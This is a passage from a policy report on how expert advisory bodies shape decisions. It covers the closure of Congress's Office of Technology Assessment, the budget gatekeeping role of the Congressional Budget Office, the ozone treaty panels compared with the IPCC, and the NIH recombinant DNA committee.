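The old grievance over missile defence counted against OTA, and many Republicans thought its staff were liberals who used science as cover. But Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, said in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the missile reports were not the main reason for its closure. Blair has an interest in defending OTA's neutrality, but the debate in Congress partly supports his account. Grassley and Ted Stevens, both Republicans, defended the office, while the Democrat Harry Reid called it "a luxury".

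Critics also complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said members had already written the relevant laws by the time its reports came out, and OTA's director admitted that this sometimes happened. But the National Academies, which also advise the government on science, often took longer than OTA, and they did more studies for Congress after OTA closed.

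Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, argue that Congress closed OTA mainly for symbolic reasons. OTA cost about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, so closing it saved very little. But it let the new leaders say they had abolished one of their own agencies before they asked the executive branch to accept deep cuts. The best evidence for this comes from David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank. He told a House committee in April 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work", but recommended abolishing it anyway. OTA could not have answered that argument by writing better or faster reports.

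OTA was also easy to sacrifice. It worked mostly for committee chairs, so other members had little to do with it, and many of the chairs were new after the election. Gibbons told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* similarly argues that neutrality had kept OTA from making enemies but had not won it members who would fight for it. Congress could also pass any bill without OTA, whose role in lawmaking was, as Bimber noted, less formal than that of Congress's other advisory agencies.

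### How a cost estimate can stop a bill

CBO began work in February 1975. Until then, Congress had depended on the president's officials for budget figures, even when President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had approved. Alice Rivlin, CBO's first director, decided that the office should estimate the effects of policies but never recommend one.

CBO's estimates have more force than OTA's reports did because Congress uses them to apply its own rules. Each year Congress can set limits on spending and deficits. CBO estimates what a bill would cost, and a joint committee of Congress estimates the effect of any tax changes. If the bill seems to break a limit, a member can raise a point of order, a formal objection that it violates the rules. *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2024) explains that Congress relies on these objections to enforce its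 budget decisions. Setting one aside in the Senate often takes 60 of the 100 votes.

The House and Senate Budget Committees, not CBO, enforce the limits, using CBO's figures (Swagel 2024, *How CBO Supports the Congress*). The agency's *CBO Describes Its Cost-Estimating Process* calls its estimates "advisory only".

Still, whether a bill breaks a spending limit can depend on a single CBO figure. Suppose a committee may spend $10 billion, and CBO expects its bill to cost between $8 billion and $16 billion. CBO publishes the middle figure, $12 billion, so the bill breaks the limit, even though it might cost less than $10 billion. Joyce (2021), in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, told a House committee that such a figure has almost no chance of being exactly right. But he thought Congress could not enforce a limit with a range, because supporters of a bill would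 quote the low end and opponents the high end.

CBO produces about 600 cost estimates in a typical year, and committees often change a bill to get a better estimate or write it with the estimate in mind from the start. Joyce's main example is the Affordable Care Act, the health law of 2010. President Obama had said that he would not sign a bill that added to the deficit, so its drafters chose many of its provisions because they knew how CBO would count them. CBO cannot vote on bills, but it acts as a gatekeeper because an unfavourable estimate "can be a death blow" to a bill, as Mochoruk and Sheiner (2015) write in *CBO Scoring of Health Legislation*.

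It is also hard to check whether the estimates were right. Most of the bills never become law, and most of the others change existing programmes, so nobody can tell later which spending the new law caused. CBO tries to make up for this by publishing its methods and much of its data, and by comparing its forecasts with those of other organisations. Its cost estimates also mostly leave out the benefits of a law. For example, a law that helps people live longer can look expensive because they will then use government health care for longer. Joyce doesn't think CBO should put a value on those benefits, which would bring it close to recommending policies, but he agrees that Congress should consider them.

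### The Clinton health plan

In 1993 President Clinton proposed health insurance for everyone. Employers would have to pay part of the premiums, and most people under 65 would buy their insurance through new regional bodies called health alliances. The White House said the plan would reduce federal deficits by about $60 billion between 1995 and 2000. In February 1994 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal* that the plan would instead increase deficits by more than $70 billion. Much of the difference came from subsidies to employers, which CBO expected to cost $25 billion more in 2000 than the White House did. CBO described the whole difference, about $130 billion over six years, as small compared with the uncertainty in the projections.

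The other dispute was over how to classify the premiums. The White House wanted to leave them out of the federal budget because people would pay them to the alliances. CBO counted them as government receipts because they would be compulsory and the alliances would act mainly as agents of the federal government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Office Sees Health Plan Widening Deficit*, premiums and subsidies together would reach $513 billion a year by 2004, nearly 20% more than Social Security. The classification did not change what families and companies would pay, but it let opponents call the plan a huge government programme. *CBO Health Care Report* (Dole, 1994), a press release from the Senate Republican leader the same day, presented it as a tax on employers.

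The Los Angeles Times' *Budget Office's Health Ruling Called Damaging* (1994) reported that White House officials had lobbied CBO for more than two months to prevent this decision. A year earlier, Clinton had told Congress that CBO's forecasts were usually closer to the truth than those of previous presidents. Now, according to Time, he dismissed CBO's objection as a "Washington policy wonk deal".

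Congress never passed the plan. It had many opponents, so it might have failed anyway, but CBO's analysis clearly made it harder to defend. CBO wrote that its role in classifying the premiums was "strictly advisory", and that neither precedent nor the usual guidelines gave a definite answer. It asked Congress and the president to settle the question by law. They could have done so, which limited CBO's power. Until they did, most people in Washington treated CBO's answer to a debatable question as the official one. People there often say of a policy's cost that "It only matters what CBO says it costs", according to the economist Henry Aaron, quoted in The American Prospect.

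OTA addressed the same subject in July 1994 with *Understanding Estimates of the Impact of Health Reform on the Federal Budget*, which explained the competing estimates from CBO, the White House and private consultants. The report could help members of Congress understand the figures, but it could not cause a bill to fail.

### The Senate's other baseline

Congress can get around CBO by changing the baseline, the starting point against which a cost is measured. For example, if a family's phone contract ends in December, renewing it for next year will cost them $600 compared with having no contract, but nothing extra compared with what they pay now.

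The law requires CBO to assume in its baseline that most temporary tax cuts will end on schedule. Many of the tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Unpacking the Senate's Updated Budget Resolution* put the cost of extending them at $3.8 trillion over ten years. Republican senators wanted to make them permanent through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, such a bill's provisions must expire or pay for themselves after the first decade, as Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025) explains.

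Lindsey Graham, the Republican who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, solved this problem by changing the baseline. He announced in April 2025 that he would treat the existing tax cuts as permanent, so that extending them would cost nothing. He cited Section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, which covers the estimates used to enforce budget rules. In a letter to the committee's senior Democrat, Swagel (2025), in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, gave the results on both baselines for the part of the bill that contained the tax cuts:

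| | CBO's baseline | Graham's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Nearly $3.5 trillion higher | $0.3 trillion lower |
| Higher deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

The presiding senator ruled that he had to rely on the Budget Committee's figures. Democrats appealed, and the Senate rejected the appeal 53 to 47, according to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies with budget*. President Trump signed the bill on 4 July. American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that CBO expected the final law to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, before interest.

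The Budget Committees had long held the authority to choose which estimates counted. A note to the House precedents in *Budget Process* (2017) traces a similar provision to before 1985. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat, said no chair had ever used the authority to create a "phony baseline" for reconciliation. But senators had CBO's own estimate when they voted and were free to disregard it.

CBO's power therefore depends on who wants to bypass its estimates. A committee whose bill is $2 billion over its limit usually has to rewrite the bill, while a united Senate majority can choose a different baseline. CBO continued to estimate the cost of bills after the vote, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion* describes its estimate for another reconciliation bill.

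### Why the budget office was safer

Congress cut several of its other agencies when it closed OTA. Between 1994 and 1996 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lost about a fifth of its staff, and CRS lost about an eighth. CBO had 218 staff in 1994 and 235 in 2015, according to Graves and Schuman.

In a speech published as Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin attributed CBO's survival to Congress's need for it, rather than to good staff and support from both parties, which OTA had also had. The Constitution gives Congress power over taxes and spending, and without its own budget office it would have to rely on the president's figures again. Science policy was not essential to Congress in the same way. If she is right, Congress would have wanted to keep CBO even if its rules had not referred to CBO's estimates.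 But the rules made the need much more immediate, because Congress could not have applied them without estimates.

CBO may also have been lucky, since the Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 had just seen it damage Clinton's health plan. The Congressional Research Service survived without a comparable role in the budget rules, perhaps because it answers questions from individual members as well as committees. An adviser can therefore survive without gaining power over legislation. But CBO's place in Congress's rules probably helped protect it from abolition, and the same rules gave it power over members' bills. Some environmental treaties and the EU AI Act also attach legal consequences to technical assessments.

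### After the technology office

No single body took over OTA's work. The National Academies hired about 50 former OTA staff. But the Academies' committees usually have to agree on a recommendation, whereas OTA could present several options. The Academies also do far more studies for the executive branch than for Congress.

The closest replacement for OTA is the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at GAO, which Congress renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004. In 2020 the team had about 70 staff and planned to grow to 140. Graves and Schuman thought it had done well, but worried that GAO's bureaucracy and auditing habits would hinder it. Blair said that GAO had not reproduced OTA's strengths, such as peer review and access to expert staff and outside advisers.

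Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would take only an appropriation, as Blair pointed out in his interview. In 2020, Graves and Schuman proposed keeping the GAO team for questions about federal programmes and adding a small office for emerging technologies. They wanted the new office to work faster and help ordinary members as well as committee chairs, which would address two of the old complaints.

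Cato Unbound doubts that a revived OTA would last. It argues that Congress created the office when both parties wanted to check the president, and that this is no longer true. It also quotes Graves's own worry that most of the support for a revival came from Democrats, which could make the office look partisan before it published anything.

Congress could make a new office harder to close by requiring a technology assessment before it votes on certain bills. But then the office could delay a bill by working slowly, or help to defeat one with an unfavourable finding. Some members worried in 1972 that OTA would make policy, and such a requirement would have given them a much better reason to oppose it.

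## Scientific panels on ozone and on climate

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates matter because Congress wrote its budget rules around them. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, similarly builds scientific assessments into international law. It requires countries to review their controls against expert assessments at least every four years, and it lets them tighten many of those controls without ratifying a new agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, also assesses research for governments, but no treaty lets governments turn its findings into binding cuts in the same way. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Protocol controls, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The UN Environment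 Programme, however, keeps warning that efforts to limit global warming fall short.

### How the ozone treaty uses its panels

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, drift up there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Scientists were still arguing about its cause when diplomats signed the Protocol in September 1987, so the treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also set out a procedure for changing the controls, which now works like this:

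1. At least a year before each review, the parties (the countries that have joined the treaty) convene panels of experts. One panel reports on the state of the ozone layer, one on what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and wildlife, and one on which uses of the chemicals industry could give up and at what cost.
2. Any party can then propose an "adjustment", such as an earlier deadline, six months before a meeting.
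3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment binds every party six months after the UN formally notifies them. A country that voted against it can escape only by leaving the treaty.

An adjustment can change the controls only on chemicals the treaty already covers. To add a new chemical, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. So far the parties have agreed on every adjustment by consensus, but the voting rule may still matter, because a country has less to gain from holding out when it knows the others can outvote it.

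In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs in rich countries by 2000. In its next assessment, in late 1991, the scientific panel found that ozone was also thinning over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, in spring and summer as well as in winter. Loss in spring and summer is more dangerous because people spend more time outdoors then. The technology panel judged that rich countries could give up almost all CFCs several years early. In November 1992 the parties met in Copenhagen and moved the deadline to the start of 1996.

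That adjustment bound every party from September 1993. At the same meeting, the parties added controls on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs and which companies were using to replace them. These controls required an amendment, which did not take effect until June 1994 and bound only the countries that had ratified it.

The old deadline of 2000 shows what the parties had planned before they read the assessment, which is better evidence of influence than most cases offer. But NASA also raised alarm in February 1992, when it announced record levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the far north. Within days, President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. Nobody can separate the effect of the panel's report on the Copenhagen decision from the effect of this news.

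The technology panel comes closest to being a gatekeeper. When a country asks to keep using a banned chemical for an essential purpose, as several did with CFCs in asthma inhalers, the panel reviews the request and recommends an answer to the parties, who decide. Many of the panel's experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals, which creates an obvious risk of capture, but companies selling substitutes had a reason to contradict anyone who claimed that a chemical had no replacement. Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the panel's experts much of the credit for the treaty's success, because they knew how to replace the chemicals and learned from one another while writing the reports.

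### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The scientific panel's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. The panel has published the executive summary of its 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

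The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. American government scientists blamed unusual winds around Antarctica and said that the ozone layer should still recover later this century. NOAA (2026) quotes their estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak in 2000.

An exemption in the treaty could slow the ozone layer's recovery. It covers ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because very little was expected to escape. Reimann (2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in the reference case. If that continued, recovery over the middle latitudes would come about seven years later. Emissions would also stop falling around 2045, according to MIT, because growing leaks would cancel out cuts elsewhere. The parties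 to the treaty will have to decide what to do, and the cost will fall on an industry that has so far had no limits on this use.

### Who writes the climate panel's reports

Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own. They produce three main reports every five to seven years, covering the physical science, the effects of warming and how to adapt, and ways to cut emissions. The panel's rules require it to be neutral about policy. IPCC scientists often describe their work as "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive", so they may estimate how much a carbon tax would cut emissions but should not tell a government to adopt one.

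Scientists draft an outline for each climate panel report, and the panel's 195 member governments approve it. Governments also nominate authors and elect the scientists who choose among the nominees. The authors then write the chapters and answer comments from other experts and from governments. Government delegates go through the "summary for policymakers" line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this division of work while comparing the climate panel with a new UN panel on AI.

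Approving an outline can be as contentious as approving a summary. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, complained after a session in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025 that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents. Scientists who write honestly can still miss what a government kept out of the outline, as the pesticide panel missed the farm workers.

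#### What delegates removed in 2014

By 2014, countries had spent almost 20 years trying to negotiate binding limits on emissions. Economists had warned from the start that this would be hard, because each country gains from the others' cuts whether or not it makes any itself. The draft summary of the 2014 report on cutting emissions said so clearly, but *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (Tol, 2022) reports that delegates would not approve it. Robert Stavins, an economist who led the chapter on international agreements, wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that delegates cut almost three-quarters of the section's text, because any sentence that made one government uncomfortable had to be removed.

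The full chapter survived, so readers could still find what the delegates had removed from the summary. Negotiators hardly needed the deleted material. Eight months later, in Lima, they abandoned binding targets and let each country propose its own, a change that Tol says senior negotiators had already discussed openly. The deletion mainly hurt journalists, voters and officials who read only the summary.

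Governments have also objected for reasons that had little to do with embarrassment. In the 1990s a group of economists valued the risk of death by what people would pay to reduce it, which made lives in rich countries appear worth more. India and other poorer countries protested, and the panel disowned the chapter in its summary. Tol thinks the panel should have defended the research. But how to value lives is partly a moral question, and scientists have no special right to settle it for everyone. Switzerland objected to another economics chapter because, its officials admitted in private, they thought calculating the best carbon tax came too close to telling governments what to do.

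### Is consensus too cautious?

If any government can block a sentence, the summary might systematically understate the danger. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", not only because of governments but also because they value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism. In 2007, for example, the IPCC's main projections of sea-level rise left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the authors could not agree on how to estimate them.

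Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) checked earlier projections against measurements in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*. Temperatures had risen about as much as the IPCC expected, but the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2 millimetres. The panel had been too cautious about sea level, which its scientists understood less well than warming.

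The IPCC has also overstated the danger. In its 2007 report, it claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound basis, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. Tol complains that recent reports rely heavily on scenarios in which the world returns to coal, and that people too often treat these as what will happen without new policies. Cheaper wind power, solar power and batteries have since made such a return hard to imagine.

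The need for consensus does seem to make the IPCC slow to include dangers that scientists cannot yet measure well. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that the IPCC plays down climate change. Line-by-line approval lets governments remove whatever they find awkward, and in 2014 they removed a finding about diplomacy, not the rate of warming.

### How carbon removal entered the plans

The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions drew on hundreds of scenarios, computer-generated accounts of how energy use, land use and emissions might change over a century. Fuss and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on Negative Emissions*, counted 116 consistent with keeping warming below 2°C, the goal governments had adopted. Of these, 101 relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air. In most of them, this meant growing plants, burning them for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide from the chimney and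 storing it underground. Nobody had tried this at close to the scale the scenarios needed.

The modellers had not set out to promote the method. Their models looked for the cheapest way to meet the goal, and counted future costs for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $200 in 60 years' time costs:

$200 ÷ 1.05⁶⁰ ≈ $11 in today's terms

If cutting a tonne of emissions now costs $50 and removing a tonne later costs the equivalent of $11, a model that minimizes cost will select later removal. Emissions also kept rising while governments negotiated, so fewer scenarios could meet the goal without removing some of the carbon afterwards.

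Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in *The Politics of Anticipation* (2018) that by presenting large-scale carbon removal in these scenarios as a normal part of reaching 2°C, the IPCC helped make an untested method seem like a legitimate part of climate policy. Governments could then keep an ambitious goal without making the immediate cuts it would otherwise have required. In 2015 the Paris Agreement called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The scenarios had made that aim look feasible, though governments had other reasons to like a target that leaves room for some emissions.

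Modellers reply that a scenario only shows what would follow from certain assumptions. In *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values* (2014), Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who helped lead the 2014 report, and his colleague Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. The 2014 summary did warn that carbon removal was uncertain and risky. It also reported that when modellers ruled out capturing and storing carbon, many models could no longer meet the goal, and the median cost of meeting it more than doubled in those that could. On this view, leaving removal out would have misled governments about how difficult their target had become.

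Van Vuuren and colleagues (2018) gave a more practical answer in *Alternative Pathways to the 1.5°C Target*. They modelled changes such as eating less meat and switching to electricity faster, and found that these greatly reduced the need for carbon removal but did not eliminate it. The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C, published the same year, highlighted one path that relied on forests to absorb carbon and did not use the plant-burning method.

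Governments could therefore ask for other scenarios and get them, which makes the modellers' effect on policy look more like influence than power. But few research groups run these models, and Tol points out that the experts who build the scenarios are largely the same people who assess them for the IPCC. A minister who wants a second opinion may end up asking another of the same experts.

The IPCC is also preparing a report on how to count carbon removal, due in 2027 according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. This report could have more direct consequences than a scenario, because countries must use IPCC methods when they report their emissions under the Paris Agreement. A method for counting removals could therefore affect whether a country appears to have met its target.

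### Why ozone was easier

Clearer warnings alone do not explain the ozone panels' success. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC calculated that emissions of carbon dioxide would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to keep its concentration in the air from rising, and governments understood this but did not make the cuts.

The two treaties differ more than the panels do. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that refuse to join, and has a fund that helps developing countries pay to phase out the chemicals. In 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, so even a unanimous IPCC finding cannot tighten any country's target.

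But governments accepted strong rules on ozone partly because they were cheap. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988, before the treaty came into force, that it would stop making them. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites American estimates from the 1980s that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. The United States therefore did not face a prisoners' dilemma. Fossil fuels, by contrast, still supplied most of the world's energy, and some countries' economies depended on selling them.

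Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, allow a rough test of these explanations. They do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the planet, and in 2016 the parties to the ozone treaty agreed to cut their production and use. Global production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Many of the same governments have failed to make comparable cuts in carbon dioxide.

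HFCs were new to the treaty, so the parties needed an amendment and could not use the adjustment rule. Companies already had substitutes for many uses, and the fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 developing countries. This suggests that affordable substitutes matter more than any voting rule, although three decades of working together under the treaty probably helped too. The adjustment rule seems to have mattered mostly because it let the parties act in months instead of years once they wanted to.

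### The fight over the next climate reports

The Montreal Protocol fixes how often its panels must report. IPCC members have to agree on a new timetable for each round of reports, which gives any of them a chance to delay it. Agreeing used to take minutes, but since 2024 members have failed six times to set the dates for the seventh round.

Governments disagree mainly about the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to finish at a UN summit in late 2028. The scientists leading the work proposed to complete all three reports by September 2028. Many European countries, small island states and the world's poorest countries support this schedule. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want the reports on the effects of warming and on cutting emissions published in 2029, as Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*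 (2026) describes. China and Kenya have also resisted the earlier schedule.

*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) gives both sides' reasons. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, says a rushed process would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who often fit the unpaid work around their regular jobs. Russia's economy ministry says that tying the reports to UN negotiations would threaten the panel's independence. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, thinks some countries are using the timetable to stall. Major oil producers are among those asking for more time, and they have an obvious interest in avoiding new evidence at the summit. The concern about excluding scientists from poorer countries is still reasonable, and some of those countries have suggested ways to address it without missing the summit. Zambia, for instance, proposed more support for developing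 countries and reviews that do not overlap.

The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* argues that the panel's success has made it more political. The Paris process names the IPCC as a source of the "best available science" for the stocktake, so its reports now feed directly into negotiations. In 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked formal recognition of the 1.5°C report at a UN summit because they feared it would commit them to the lower limit. The IPCC still has no right to command governments, but those that dislike its findings now have more reason to fight over when its reports are published.

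The United States, which had been the IPCC's largest funder, sent no envoys to the panel's session in Hangzhou in February 2025. In January 2026 President Trump withdrew the country from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies, which the White House called "wasteful, ineffective, or harmful" (Semafor, *US withdraws from key UN climate treaty and 65 other groups*, 2026). Yet scientists from the American agencies NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration are still among the four co-chairs of the 2026 ozone assessment.

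In October 2026 the IPCC's members met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree on a budget or a timetable for the panel's next reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that this left the panel with a "serious funding crisis". *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter the next month in which scientists working on the reports warned about the money and the schedule. On 4 December the members agreed on a budget for 2027, so the scientists can keep working, but put off the timetable until their next in-person session, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). The panel plans to meet in Singapore in March 2027. Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had said that all three reports could be ready for the 2028 summit only if governments settled the timetable by the end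 of 2026. If he is right, negotiators in 2028 may have to rely on reports from 2022 about the effects of warming and how to cut emissions.

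## The US advisory committee on genetic engineering

Like the imaginary biologists, eleven American scientists worried about a laboratory technique. In July 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to put off some genetic engineering experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee on the dangers. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. The committee, like the ozone panels, could only give advice, but NIH made much of that advice a condition of its research grants. Some biologists could not start an experiment until the committee had approved their materials or plans. The committee later lost this role in stages, and by 2019 it no longer reviewed individual experiments.

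### The pause and the Asilomar conference

By 1973 biologists could cut out a piece of DNA from one species, join it to DNA from another and grow copies of this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. They mostly used E. coli, which also lives in the human gut, so bacteria with dangerous new genes might spread among people. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), eleven scientists called for a pause on two kinds of experiments. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

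*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that everyone observed the pause, although nobody could enforce it and many scientists disliked it. Several groups had been planning such experiments, so the letter clearly changed what people did. It probably helped that the eleven asked for a delay rather than a ban and stopped their own experiments too. They also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, since the pause held up their own field.

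In February 1975 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and four colleagues held an international conference at Asilomar, California, to decide how research could resume. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 journalists. The organizers invited people who were doing or planning the research, and experts who could help judge its hazards. They did not ask governments to send official representatives.

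The participants agreed that most of the research could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels, each of which added to the precautions below it:

| Estimated risk | Example | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
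| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making a very dangerous human germ resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

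The weakened bacteria were the most important precaution, because strains that could not survive outside a laboratory would do little harm if they escaped, even if the other precautions failed. The participants also agreed to put off some experiments, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs. In a show of hands, a large majority supported the draft's main recommendation.

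The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the final statement was about laboratory safety. Critics later complained that the conference had ignored biological weapons, genetic screening, gene therapy and engineered crops. Berg replied that these possibilities were still far off, and that a three-day meeting had to deal with the experiments people were about to do. David Baltimore, another organizer, asked the government about biological weapons. An official at the US arms control agency answered in July 1975 that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited using recombinant DNA to make them.

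The participants also never discussed who would check that laboratories followed the rules. The organizers had included a proposal in their draft, but took it out of the final statement and attached a possible scheme to their report instead.

### How advice became a condition of funding

The new NIH committee first met immediately after Asilomar, and NIH adopted the conference's recommendations until the committee could write more detailed ones. The committee's first full draft, in July 1975, drew many critical letters, mostly for being too lax. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item.

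The committee's chairman, DeWitt Stetten, then telephoned Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, to say that the country had its rules. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that Stetten came back looking crushed and told the others, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." NIH had no legal duty to hold one, and many scientists resented it. Fredrickson held the hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

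The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) noted when it announced them. For example, the Asilomar recommendations let a biologist put a harmless piece of a monkey virus into E. coli with minimal precautions, while the guidelines required one of the two highest levels of precaution. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) stated that anyone who broke the rules would lose their NIH funding. NIH had considered leaving the Asilomar recommendations in place, but expected scientists to follow them less and less because there was no penalty for ignoring them.

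The committee also gained a direct role. It had to certify that the weakened bacteria were safe enough before a biologist could start a moderate- or high-risk experiment. Anyone with an NIH grant needed its approval to grow more than ten litres of bacteria with DNA known to make harmful products. The committee became a gatekeeper because, like the Congressional Budget Office, it supplied judgements that someone else's rules required.

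These rules did not apply to companies that took no NIH money. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government document, explained that no existing law could force privately funded institutions to obey the guidelines. The government instead offered to process their patent applications faster if they certified that they were following the guidelines at least in part. Many companies also chose to send the committee information about their work. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* claims that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines, but documents from the time contradict this.

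### Looser rules and new members

Within six months of issuing the guidelines, NIH knew it needed to change them. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists who wrote them should have consulted more experts on infectious disease, who understood how unlikely the laboratory strain of E. coli was to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not set out a procedure for revising the rules, and the changes took until January 1979. Meanwhile, environmental groups went to court, and officials held two more rounds of hearings.

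The revised guidelines exempted many experiments and reduced the precautions for others. They also gave universities more responsibility and included a procedure for changing the rules, or abolishing them when they were no longer needed. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, took over appointing the committee's members. He also added more members who were not scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine. The new chairman, Ray Thornton, was a former congressman. Fredrickson had doubted that laypeople could follow the science, but he later decided they had helped calm the political dispute.

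### Reviewing the first gene-transfer trial

By 1982 the committee had much less to do, because laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts. Then *Splicing Life*, a report by a presidential ethics commission, suggested that the committee could review plans to put new genes into people. Under a procedure NIH published in January 1984, a subcommittee would examine each plan first, the full committee would review the subcommittee's recommendation, and the director of NIH would decide.

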